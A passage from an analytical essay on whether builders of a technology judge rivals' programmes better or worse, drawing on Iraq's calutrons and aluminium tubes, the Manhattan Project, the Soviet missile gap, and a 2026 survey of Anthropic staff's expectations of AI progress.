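Obsolescence explains why analysts weren't looking for calutrons, but it explains less well how they missed a programme with 20,000 workers. Calutrons need large buildings and a lot of electricity, and the agencies had always assumed that satellites and electronic surveillance would detect this deployment signature in a project's infancy. But Iraq did part of the work inside Al-Tuwaitha, a well-known nuclear research complex, where extra buildings were less conspicuous than a new plant in the desert would have been. Iraq was also developing gas centrifuges and chemical enrichment, as a 1991 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted. Analysts who expected a modern method and found signs of one had little reason to search for another.

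At least one person, the Geneva physicist André Gsponer, says he worked out in 1979 that Iraq had chosen the method (*Iraq's calutrons*, 2001). He traces the project to connections that the Iraqi physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar made in Geneva, around the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Gsponer did not write his report until 1995, four years after the inspectors' discovery, so it can't count as a dated forecast. If he is right, though, the age of the technology did not mislead someone who had information about the Iraqis themselves.

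Obsolescence probably explains a good part of the failure, and concealment and the distraction of the centrifuges explain much of the rest. It is less clear whether building was to blame, because a country that had never enriched uranium could have read in any history of the subject that calutrons were out of date. Showing that experience made things worse would require an example of an intelligence service without it that did better.

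### Taking success at home as proof

The scientists who knew most about nuclear fission were also the most afraid of a German atomic bomb. They had good reasons to think that Germany was ahead. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938. German scientists had begun uranium research two years before the Americans, as HistoryNet recounts, and the Germans quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, used in one type of reactor, after an Allied raid damaged it. Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, was working for Germany. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the Nuclear Museum, says his presence there kept the Manhattan Project's scientists and leaders afraid.

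These facts were strong evidence that Germany could work on a bomb, but they did not show that it had chosen to build one on the necessary scale. In June 1942, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the project's own physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, as Belfield and Ruhl note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Other arms production needed the manpower and materials. By the end of that year, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed and continued only with research.

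In December 1942, while the Germans were giving up on a bomb, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. It used graphite to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. German physicists had tested graphite that was too impure and concluded that graphite wouldn't work, which was one reason they depended on heavy water from Norway. The Americans now had direct proof that a reactor was possible and that graphite, an ordinary industrial material, would work in one. They could easily imagine the Germans making the same discovery, and couldn't see that the Germans had already ruled graphite out.

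General Groves ordered an intelligence mission to find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb. Its code name was Alsos, Greek for "groves", and the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) reports that he was infuriated when he found out. Alsos teams followed the advancing armies into Italy, France and Germany and captured scientists, uranium ore and thousands of documents. The mission's scientific head, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, had not worked on the bomb, so he could not have revealed its secrets if the Germans had caught him, and he knew many of the European physicists he was looking for.

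Clues found in France and the Netherlands led the team to the university at Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists. French troops under American command took the city in November 1944. The captured scientists wouldn't talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers and concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Years later he called this "irrefutable documentary evidence", as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. According to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the German programme appeared stillborn to Goudsmit in November, but the Allies knew for certain only in the spring of 1945, when they had got far enough into Germany to see for themselves. By then, Allied troops were taking apart an experimental reactor at Haigerloch.

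The Manhattan Project is good evidence against the idea that building calms people. The Americans solved one problem after another between 1942 and 1944, yet many of them still feared a German bomb until someone went to check. They learned from their work that a bomb was possible and roughly what it took to make one, but nothing about what Speer had decided.

The atomic bomb case is weaker evidence that building *caused* the fear of a German bomb. Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about one in August 1939, before the United States had a bomb programme. Their alarm came from understanding the physics, and people who didn't understand it had no idea there was anything to fear. The alarm wasn't unreasonable either. Belfield and Ruhl regard the race against Germany as a mistake in hindsight, but they think the scientists were surely right to press for a bomb in 1942, given the intelligence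 they had.

The German physicists made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Americans. In the summer of 1945, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a house in the English countryside, and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived on 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Americans had used an atomic bomb. He had worked on uranium since 1939 without producing a working reactor, and he found it hard to accept that anyone else had gone so much further. Like the Americans who had overestimated the German programme, the Germans judged their rivals by the results of their own work.

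Groves fits this pattern less well, because he had succeeded in building the atomic bomb and still expected the Soviet Union to take twenty years or more. Builders who succeed can conclude either that the technology can be built or that only a country like theirs can build it. The distortion view gives no way to predict which lesson they will draw, so it is harder to test than it looks.

### Needing the threat

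Budgets, as well as habits of thought, can distort builders' judgement. The bomber forecasts of 1955 led many people in Washington to believe that the Soviet Union could soon disarm the United States in a surprise attack unless the Air Force got its new B-52 bombers faster. In 1956, Congress voted the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. The Air Force knew more about bombers than any other part of the government, but it also stood to gain the most from a high estimate.

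Officials find it hard to get technical knowledge that isn't shaped by the interests of the people who provide it. The same problem appears in Air Force and contractor estimates of Soviet missiles, in the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan, and in AI companies' lobbying over China.

A financial interest doesn't always favour alarm, however. A military service promoting its own weapon may want to play down the threat that justifies a competing one, and Groves's confidence suited his wish to preserve the American monopoly. People who have never built anything, such as a senator whose state has a bomber factory, can also gain from a frightening rival. Financial interest is therefore the least distinctive part of the case against builders. Building adds authority, because outsiders find it hard to contradict an exaggeration by the only people who understand the machine.

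### AI's own builders

AI allows a more direct test of whether building calms people, because pollsters can ask its builders and the public the same questions. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its own staff and a sample of American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the staff, but 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

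The staff expected much faster progress than the public did, which is the opposite of what we would see if building AI mainly taught people how hard it is.

Some details of the survey may have widened the gap. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, the latter from an opt-in online panel. Depending on the question, between 12 and 21 percent of the adults answered that they didn't know, and the researchers left those answers out. The staff didn't have that option and could only skip a question. When the pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39 to 44 percent. These effects are far too small to close a gap of about fifty points.

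The survey does not show that working at Anthropic produced these expectations. People who think AI will change everything are more likely to apply for a job there, and many employees have a financial stake in being right. The respondents came from every department, so they probably included many people who have never trained a model. Some of them may be in MacKenzie's certainty trough, because they are committed to the technology but don't build it.

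The staff also seem to generalise from their own unusual workplace. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59 percent of the staff. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median adult's beliefs implied American economic growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. Beliefs about time saved accounted for the largest part of that difference. Anthropic employs many programmers, whose work suits AI particularly well, and they may naturally expect other people's work to change as fast as theirs. An American estimator who assumed that Soviet factories were like American ones was generalising in a similar way.

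Evidence is mixed on whether people who build AI fear fast progress as well as expect it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts a public that finds AI modestly useful with the many people building it, or using it obsessively, who worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, relays a later Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models, and that some were debating whether to train new ones at all. By contrast, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the interviewer Robert Wiblin about surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic than the American public, which feared that AI would erode human abilities and escape control.

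These findings may be compatible. Pew's experts don't necessarily work at the companies with the most powerful unreleased models, and a person can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still think it might kill everyone. The press reports also have a selection problem, since worried employees have more reason than others to talk to journalists. Still, if building AI reliably made people less afraid, we wouldn't expect so much alarm among staff at the leading laboratories.

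But the builders may be right. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts of AI with what happened over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were the main group to err towards optimism, and only slightly. Most of what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. Todd says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

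This is a serious point against the distortion view. Company leaders have an obvious commercial reason to promise a lot, yet they came closer than disinterested forecasters with excellent general records. The comparison covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress, which makes anyone who tends to predict fast progress look more accurate. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 91 percent as a symptom of bias. If the staff turn out to be right about 2030, their experience will have made them both more accurate and less calm, which would support the claim about accuracy but contradict the claim that building reduces fear.

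Todd's comparison concerns how fast the technology as a whole advances, where builders should have their greatest advantage. Anthropic's survey covered capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time saved and finding new work, but not how quickly laboratories in another country were moving. An employee who expects AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 might assume that Chinese laboratories will reach that point at about the same time, as the Manhattan Project's scientists assumed of Germany, or many years later, as Groves assumed of the Soviet Union.

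## The case that evidence and incentives matter more than experience

Some people think most bad estimates of rivals' AI happen because the estimators lack facts, have been deceived, or stand to gain from a particular answer. Technical skill fixes none of these problems, so on this view it hardly matters whether the estimators have ever built AI. For example, an Anthropic employee who wants to know how far a Chinese laboratory has progressed needs facts about that laboratory, and training more models at Anthropic won't supply them.

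If evidence and incentives matter more than experience, estimates of a rival's AI should improve when the evidence improves, whoever makes them, and errors should tend to favor the estimators' interests. States that build AI and states that don't should do about equally well when they have the same evidence and interests.

### What skill can't supply

American estimates of Iraq before the 2003 invasion suffered from missing facts, deception and bad incentives. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme since 1991.

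The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) reports that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy chemical weapons. President George W. Bush had set up the commission to find out why US estimates of Iraq's weapons were wrong. An American bomb designer could explain how Iraq might restart its nuclear work, but would not know what Saddam had told those advisers.

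Deception is just as hard for an engineer to detect. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, made up a story that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons and told it to a foreign intelligence service. The Pentagon circulated almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001, although the foreign service would not let the Americans question him directly. A biologist could have judged whether such a factory would work, but not whether Curveball had ever seen one. The National Security Archive notes suggestions that Iraqi intelligence planted other false reports, and that some exiles shaped theirs to influence American policy. Such lies last until someone gets independent evidence. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles lasted until American satellites photographed the launch sites.

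Besides budgets, incentives include the fear of blame. In November 1990, American agencies thought that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned how much they had missed, and the CIA faced harsh criticism. An analyst who had lived through that had more to fear from wrongly clearing Iraq than from wrongly accusing it.

An estimator with poor evidence and nothing at stake should err in both directions, overrating some rivals and underrating others. In a 2009 article on the missile gap, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon used the term "biased overestimation" for errors that tend to make a rival look too strong. Errors that lean this way are a reason to examine the estimators as well as their evidence.

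### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy, starting with an order for 60,000. Jordan seized a container of about 2,000 of them, and American analysts obtained samples. United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes in this way for any purpose, so the only question was what Iraq wanted them for.

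The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled tube called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle contains slightly more uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so a country that wants a bomb has to connect thousands of them.

The CIA's analysts argued mainly that the tubes resembled centrifuge rotors. The alloy was strong enough, and the inner diameter nearly matched one that the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe had described in an unclassified report. Iraq had asked for very exact dimensions and offered up to $17.50 a tube, which seemed extravagant for a single-use rocket. A contractor spun one at 60,000 revolutions per minute. The analysts admitted that the tubes would make an old-fashioned centrifuge, but they expected Iraq to build whatever it could. Iraq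 had already used outdated calutrons, which the agencies had missed before 1991.

The US Energy Department runs the national laboratories that developed American centrifuges. Its specialists agreed that Iraq could make rotors from the tubes but thought this very unlikely. The tubes were too narrow, and their walls were about three times as thick as those of Zippe's rotors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested them and found that a centrifuge made from one would do only a quarter or a fifth of the work of the prototype that Iraq had built before the Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make one bomb a year, and no country seeking its first bomb had run so many. No one had seen Iraq ordering the bearings, end caps and casings for them either.

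The spinning tests were also inconclusive, because they were brief and rotors have to run continuously for years. One Energy Department analyst compared the CIA's tests to revving a car engine and concluding that the car could cross the country at that speed.

The specialists also had a better explanation, which was that the tubes were for rockets. In 1996, Iraq had told international inspectors about a stock of tubes for an 81-millimetre rocket copied from the Italian Medusa. Those tubes had the same length, diameter and wall thickness as the new ones, and Iraq said they were made of the same alloy. The Energy Department pointed out that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy equipment, which could explain the exact dimensions. The price wasn't extravagant either, since an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube with looser requirements.

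The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, and found no evidence that Iraq had meant them for centrifuges. Iraqi rockets had been missing their targets, and the head of the military industries wanted quick results. The engineers had no time to work out the cause, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that would help, and some of them did it to look effective. The Energy Department had given an explanation very close to this one, and people learn this sort of thing from working with engineers.

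But the Energy Department's reasoning about centrifuges resembled the reasoning that had failed over calutrons. In both cases experts thought that Iraq wouldn't choose such an inefficient way to enrich uranium, and they were wrong about the calutrons but right about the tubes. In 2002 they also had the records of the earlier rocket tubes, which anyone with access to the inspectors' files could have compared with the new tubes. So the specialists succeeded partly because of experience and partly because of evidence that an outsider could have used just as well.

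### Experts who got the tubes wrong

The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's official authority on conventional weapons, judged in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings because their walls seemed too thick and their precision excessive. The WMD Commission called the failure to see that the tubes suited rockets the most egregious one in the affair. Rocket makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used the same alloy. The Center's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. American engineers who designed rockets thought the tubes perfectly usable, but the CIA didn't ask them until January 2003. The government would have done better to rely on these engineers than on the Center's official experts.

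The CIA's lead analyst on the tubes, however, had worked on the American centrifuge programme at Oak Ridge until the government cancelled it in 1985, according to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003). That programme had used a very different design, and he had no first-hand knowledge of aluminium rotors. In July 2001 he presented his case in Vienna to experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors. Some of them had built and run aluminium centrifuges in the 1970s, and they spent a long time explaining what was wrong with his analysis. He returned in January 2003 with a table that compared the tubes with old centrifuges but left out the rocket, which matched them in every dimension.

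David Albright, a former inspector who runs a research institute on nuclear weapons, had publicly disputed the government's claims and relied heavily on the analyst's opponents, so his account of the analyst is probably one-sided. But the official inquiry also found that the CIA missed that the tubes matched the Medusa rocket because it was too sure of its own answer. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested tracking down the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

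The specialists were wrong about some things. The Energy Department agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Those reports turned out to depend on forged documents. Michael Levi (2004), in *Technical Difficulties*, calls the department the only consistent bright spot in the American intelligence on Iraq, but "consistent" is too generous given this record.

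The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth about the programme as a whole, although it had no centrifuge engineers. It accepted the Energy Department specialists' judgement about the tubes but weighed the remaining evidence better than they did. It found that evidence weak and concluded that Iraq was making a limited effort at most. This is the best support in the case for the view that evidence matters more than experience.

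### Why the specialists lost

Roughly ten agencies had one vote each on the NIE, and only the Energy and State Departments dissented on the tubes. Most of the agencies that sided with the CIA knew nothing about centrifuges. Peter Zimmerman, a scientist on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that majority votes are a poor way to settle scientific questions. The government had a standing committee of atomic specialists, but according to Albright nobody asked it to evaluate the tubes.

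Other people's mistakes also strengthened the majority's confidence. CIA analysts who knew little about rockets were reassured by the Army's experts. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army's experts called this a cover story, and so treated the correct explanation as further evidence of a secret nuclear programme. The CIA also had an incentive to defend the seizure in Jordan, because it would have looked foolish if the operation had caught only parts for short-range rockets.

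Political pressure is harder to establish. The WMD Commission found no evidence of it, and every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement under pressure. But an Energy Department analyst conceded to the commission that his department hadn't wanted to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme, so nobody had to order him to agree. Weeks before the agencies voted, senior officials had also begun telling the public that the tubes were for centrifuges.

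The dissent did reach senior leaders. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that Bush received a one-page summary of the NIE in early October 2002 that covered the tubes and the position of the Energy and State Departments. The nuclear inspectors briefed Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, in December. On 5 February 2003, Powell still told the UN Security Council that "most US experts" thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Most of the agencies did think so, but nearly all the people who understood centrifuges disagreed.

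The United States had builders who judged the tubes correctly, and the president had their judgement in writing, but the government still acted on the opposite conclusion. Even if the specialists had won the vote, the outcome might have been the same, since they too believed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

### What leaders and agencies notice

Powell told the Security Council that he was no centrifuge expert and was speaking as an old army trooper. He then asked why anyone would keep refining a rocket part that would soon blow up. The argument was vivid but wrong, for reasons only a specialist would have known.

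Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) offers a theory of why such arguments appeal to leaders. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Her cases were American assessments of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term, and British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. One existing theory holds that observers watch for actions that would be hard to fake, such as pulling troops out of a foreign war. Another holds that they infer intentions from military strength. Yarhi-Milo proposed that what people notice depends on their jobs and beliefs, and the cases fitted her theory better than the other two.

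According to her theory, leaders rely heavily on personal impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders. They also interpret events through what they already believe, so a leader who distrusts an adversary tends to treat a friendly gesture as a trick. Intelligence agencies mostly count the adversary's weapons and use those counts to predict its intentions.

A builder's knowledge could help an agency count weapons and judge how well they work. It would do less for a president who has formed an opinion of a rival through personal meetings. It could also mislead the agency if analysts who are good at measuring what a rival can do become too confident about what it wants. Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the leaders or the agencies judged intentions correctly, so her work can't show which of them a state should trust.

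The tubes were vivid evidence for the agencies too. After years of ambiguous reports, some officials saw the shipment as the first "in your hands" proof of an Iraqi centrifuge programme.

### How sure officials are

Missing evidence would do less harm if estimators knew how little they knew. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested whether they do. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials who were studying at defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States and came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned current facts, and some were forecasts. The officials made more than 63,000 judgements.

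They were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each person by the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered "50 percent" to everything would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent of officials scored worse than 0.25. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out what they knew. Of the officials, 96 percent would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

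Friedman also gave a random subset of the officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. They spent about two minutes reading it. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read it, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a worthwhile improvement for two minutes of reading, but these officials still did worse than a person who answered "50 percent" every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study couldn't measure how long the effect lasts.

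The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever claim a question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110 percent. Friedman suggests that something similar happened with the tubes, where the agencies concentrated on whether Iraq was building centrifuges instead of comparing all the tubes' possible uses.

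Officials who are asked whether a rival has a weapon may lean towards "yes" even when they have nothing to gain from that answer, so a run of overestimates doesn't prove that they were serving their own interests.

Friedman didn't compare builders with outsiders, and he studied quick survey answers rather than finished intelligence estimates. An earlier study that he cites found that Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts were underconfident. Another examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates and found that the judgements were overconfident at first but improved over time. The United States had nuclear weapons throughout that period, so having built them can't by itself explain the improvement.

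### AI that isn't there

A rival can also exploit an estimator's willingness to believe. The engineer and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings argues in "The AI that Wasn't There" (Texas National Security Review, *Policy Roundtable* on AI and international security, 2020) that AI progress is easy to fake.

A country may be able to fake powerful AI with only a video and a test score, whereas faking missiles requires at least putting something on a launch pad. Its developers can film fifty attempts and show only the one that worked, or have someone off camera steer the machine. They can raise the score by training the model on the test questions.

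People who have built AI systems know these tricks and would ask to choose the questions themselves, so they should be better at noticing that a claim is unproven.

But an unproven claim may still be true. Cherwell had technical reasons for doubting the German rocket, and the rocket was real. To find out whether a system works, a builder needs access to it, as the Energy Department's specialists had access to the tubes. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an outsider with a good set of new questions can learn most of what a builder can. Cummings was writing in 2020, before millions of people could use the leading models every day, and faking the abilities of a publicly available model is now much harder. A state could still fake a secret military system that no foreigner has touched. A builder could judge whether such a system was feasible, but would need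 a spy or a leak to learn whether it existed.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views answer four questions differently. The missile gap best tests whether experience can replace missing evidence, judgements of Chinese AI best test whether builders and outsiders read the same evidence differently, and Japan's Fifth Generation project best tests whether builders are less alarmed. The fourth question, who listens to the builders, arises in every case.

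| Question | Building improves judgement | Building distorts judgement | Evidence and incentives matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can experience replace missing evidence? | Partly, because builders know what any programme must get through | No, because builders fill the gaps with their own programme | No, only information about the rival can |
| Do builders and outsiders read the same evidence differently? | Yes, and builders read it better | Yes, and builders see their own choices in it | Not much, unless their interests differ |
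| Are builders less alarmed? | Yes, because they know how hard the work is | Not reliably, because they also know that it can succeed | Only if alarm would cost them something |
| Does their judgement reach those who decide? | It must, or the state gains nothing from it | Yes, sometimes with more authority than it deserves | It may, but leaders can ignore it when it doesn't suit them |

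## The missile gap: whether experience can stand in for missing evidence

Between 1957 and 1961, American analysts had to estimate the size of a Soviet missile force they couldn't see. The United States was developing missiles of the same kind, so the analysts could ask the people building them for advice. But they knew almost nothing about how many missiles the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. Their forecasts were many times too high, and stayed too high until satellites had photographed enough of the country.

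### Where the number 500 came from

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. A few weeks later it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* that he and his colleagues had expected a satellite around then. But the United States ran its satellite and missile programmes largely separately, and they were impressed that the Soviets had got both from one effort. They decided that Soviet missiles would arrive sooner than they had thought.

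In the 1958 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets would probably have their first ten ICBMs in 1959 and could have 100 about a year later and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy any. They explained in a footnote that they had picked 100 and 500 arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate how many missiles the Soviets wanted.

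The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose chapter on the missile gap appears in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, thinks the 500 came from the earlier scare about bombers. Air Force intelligence had assumed that the Soviets would want about 500 long-range bombers, because American studies suggested an attacker would need that many. Analysts in the CIA's economic division doubted it. They had photographs of new bombers at a Moscow factory, with tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force's forecast assumed ten.

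The CIA's analysts knew much less about aircraft than the Air Force did, but they knew how to read factory markings, and they were right about the bombers. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

### Too few tests for so many missiles

People close to the American missile programme were among the first to notice that the forecast didn't make sense. One was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM. In Convair's experience, engineers had to test a missile at least twenty times before anyone could rely on it, and building launch sites and control centres took still longer. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six Soviet ICBM tests.

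Stuart Symington, a senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote to President Eisenhower about the problem. *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* pointed out that the United States would have fired about 100 Atlas missiles in tests by the time it had 64 ready for use in 1961. By that comparison, the Soviets could hardly get from six tests to 500 missiles in two or three years.

This was a good use of hands-on experience, because the two figures were incompatible. But Lanphier and Symington could not tell from experience which figure was wrong. They decided that the CIA had missed most of the tests. Symington passed on two unnamed sources' reports of about 60 and about 45 long-range firings in 1957 alone. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, had an Air Force colonel investigate the reports, and the colonel found nothing to support them. The sources had probably counted tests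 of shorter-range missiles. Over the following months Dulles and his staff came to accept the other explanation, that the forecast of 500 missiles was too high.

Stoertz thought that people like Lanphier sincerely believed the Soviets were well ahead, because they saw their own programmes as short of money and assumed that the Soviets had unlimited funds. Convair also stood to sell more missiles if the threat was large. Time reported that Eisenhower privately suspected "overzealous missilemakers" of fanning demands for bigger programmes. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that he reminded Symington, in a meeting, that the Soviets had built only a small fraction of the bombers some people had forecast. Lanphier probably wanted more than to sell the Atlas, since he gave up his job. He eventually resigned from Convair amid allegations that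 he was drumming up business for it, and campaigned in public for six months, according to GBH's *Interview with Thomas Lanphier, 1986*.

### What a panel of missile builders concluded

In August 1959 Dulles asked a panel of outside experts, chaired by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, to review the evidence. The members included the general who ran the Army's missile agency, the admiral in charge of the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, and a general from the Air Force division that was developing the Atlas. In *Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower*, Dulles described them as experts involved in the American missile programme. This makes the panel a good test of whether experience can make up for missing evidence.

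*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, recounts that the panel correctly put the Soviet missile's weight at about 500,000 pounds and its warhead's at 6,000. The members also had a sense of how often a determined programme would test. Some of them had met in November 1958, after ten Soviet tests, and had expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in August, the Soviets had carried out only 15 more, so the members concluded that there was no "crash" programme.

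Hyland, Irvine and colleagues did much worse on numbers. In *Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel on Status of the Soviet ICBM* (1959), they expected the Soviets to have their first ten missiles very soon and 100 by late 1960 or later. They thought the Soviets would deploy no more than 400 to 500, and could reach that total by late 1962. In mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 launchers.

The panel also used American progress to judge Soviet progress. It found no hard evidence for the official estimate that half of Soviet warheads would land within about five nautical miles of their targets. But recent American tests had gone well, which suggested that accuracy was easier to achieve than expected. The panel therefore wrote that Soviet accuracy would be no worse than the estimate "and may very well be better". The Manhattan Project's scientists had reasoned about Germany in the same way.

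The members acknowledged that no evidence supported or contradicted their belief in the first ten missiles, and that nobody had found a factory or a base. They called this "alarming". In a separate memorandum, *Intelligence Panel Urges Expanded U-2 Reconnaissance to Locate Soviet Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, Hyland (1959) passed on their request for more flights by the U-2, the high-altitude spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956.

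### The forecast and the outcome

The agencies accepted that there was no crash programme, and in February 1960 they issued NIE 11-8-59, the U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. Its conclusions were the first to forecast how many missiles the Soviets would have on launchers, ready to fire, as well as how many they would own. The table compares these forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had, which American analysts worked out later in the 1960s.

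| Date | Majority forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | No separate figure | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | No separate figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | No separate figure | 91 |

For mid-1961 the majority forecast was between 35 and 50 times too high. For mid-1962 it was seven to nine times too high.

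The agencies had no Soviet bases to count, so they worked from what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. They made assumptions about the missile's accuracy and reliability, then calculated how many the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and missile sites. They concluded that 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961 would do severe damage. Only a crash programme could produce that many, and they saw no sign of one. They therefore estimated a smaller force, large enough to deter the United States or to strike first if war seemed imminent. Their range ran from the output of one missile factory to the output of two.

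The Air Force accepted that there was no crash programme but thought the Soviets were aiming at "decisive military superiority", so its figures kept climbing, to 880 by mid-1964. The dispute was therefore mostly about Soviet intentions, which a state cannot learn by building missiles such as the Atlas.

Stoertz gave the clearest testimony that hands-on experience helped. In 1957 and 1958, he said, nobody had deployed an ICBM, so the analysts "couldn't even go to American designers" to find out what deployment involved. The United States got its first Atlas missiles ready for use in September 1959. As the American programme advanced, the CIA's analysts learned that a missile force needed launchers, maintenance and trained troops as well as missiles. Kaplan adds that the support equipment proved much bulkier and slower to install than they had imagined. The analysts pushed back their estimates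 of when the Soviets could have a given number of missiles.

Two other things lowered the forecast at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to experience. Stoertz gave equal weight to the slowdown in Soviet testing. The agencies had also changed what they were forecasting. The 500 in the 1958 estimate was what the Soviets could build, while the February 1960 figures were what they probably would build. Thomas Gates, the Defense Secretary, told Congress about the change, and the columnist Joseph Alsop accused the administration of trying to read the Russian mind. Stoertz thought the change was smaller than Gates had made it sound. He said no estimate can be purely about capability, since the Soviets could have spent half their national product on weapons.

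### The missing deployment signature

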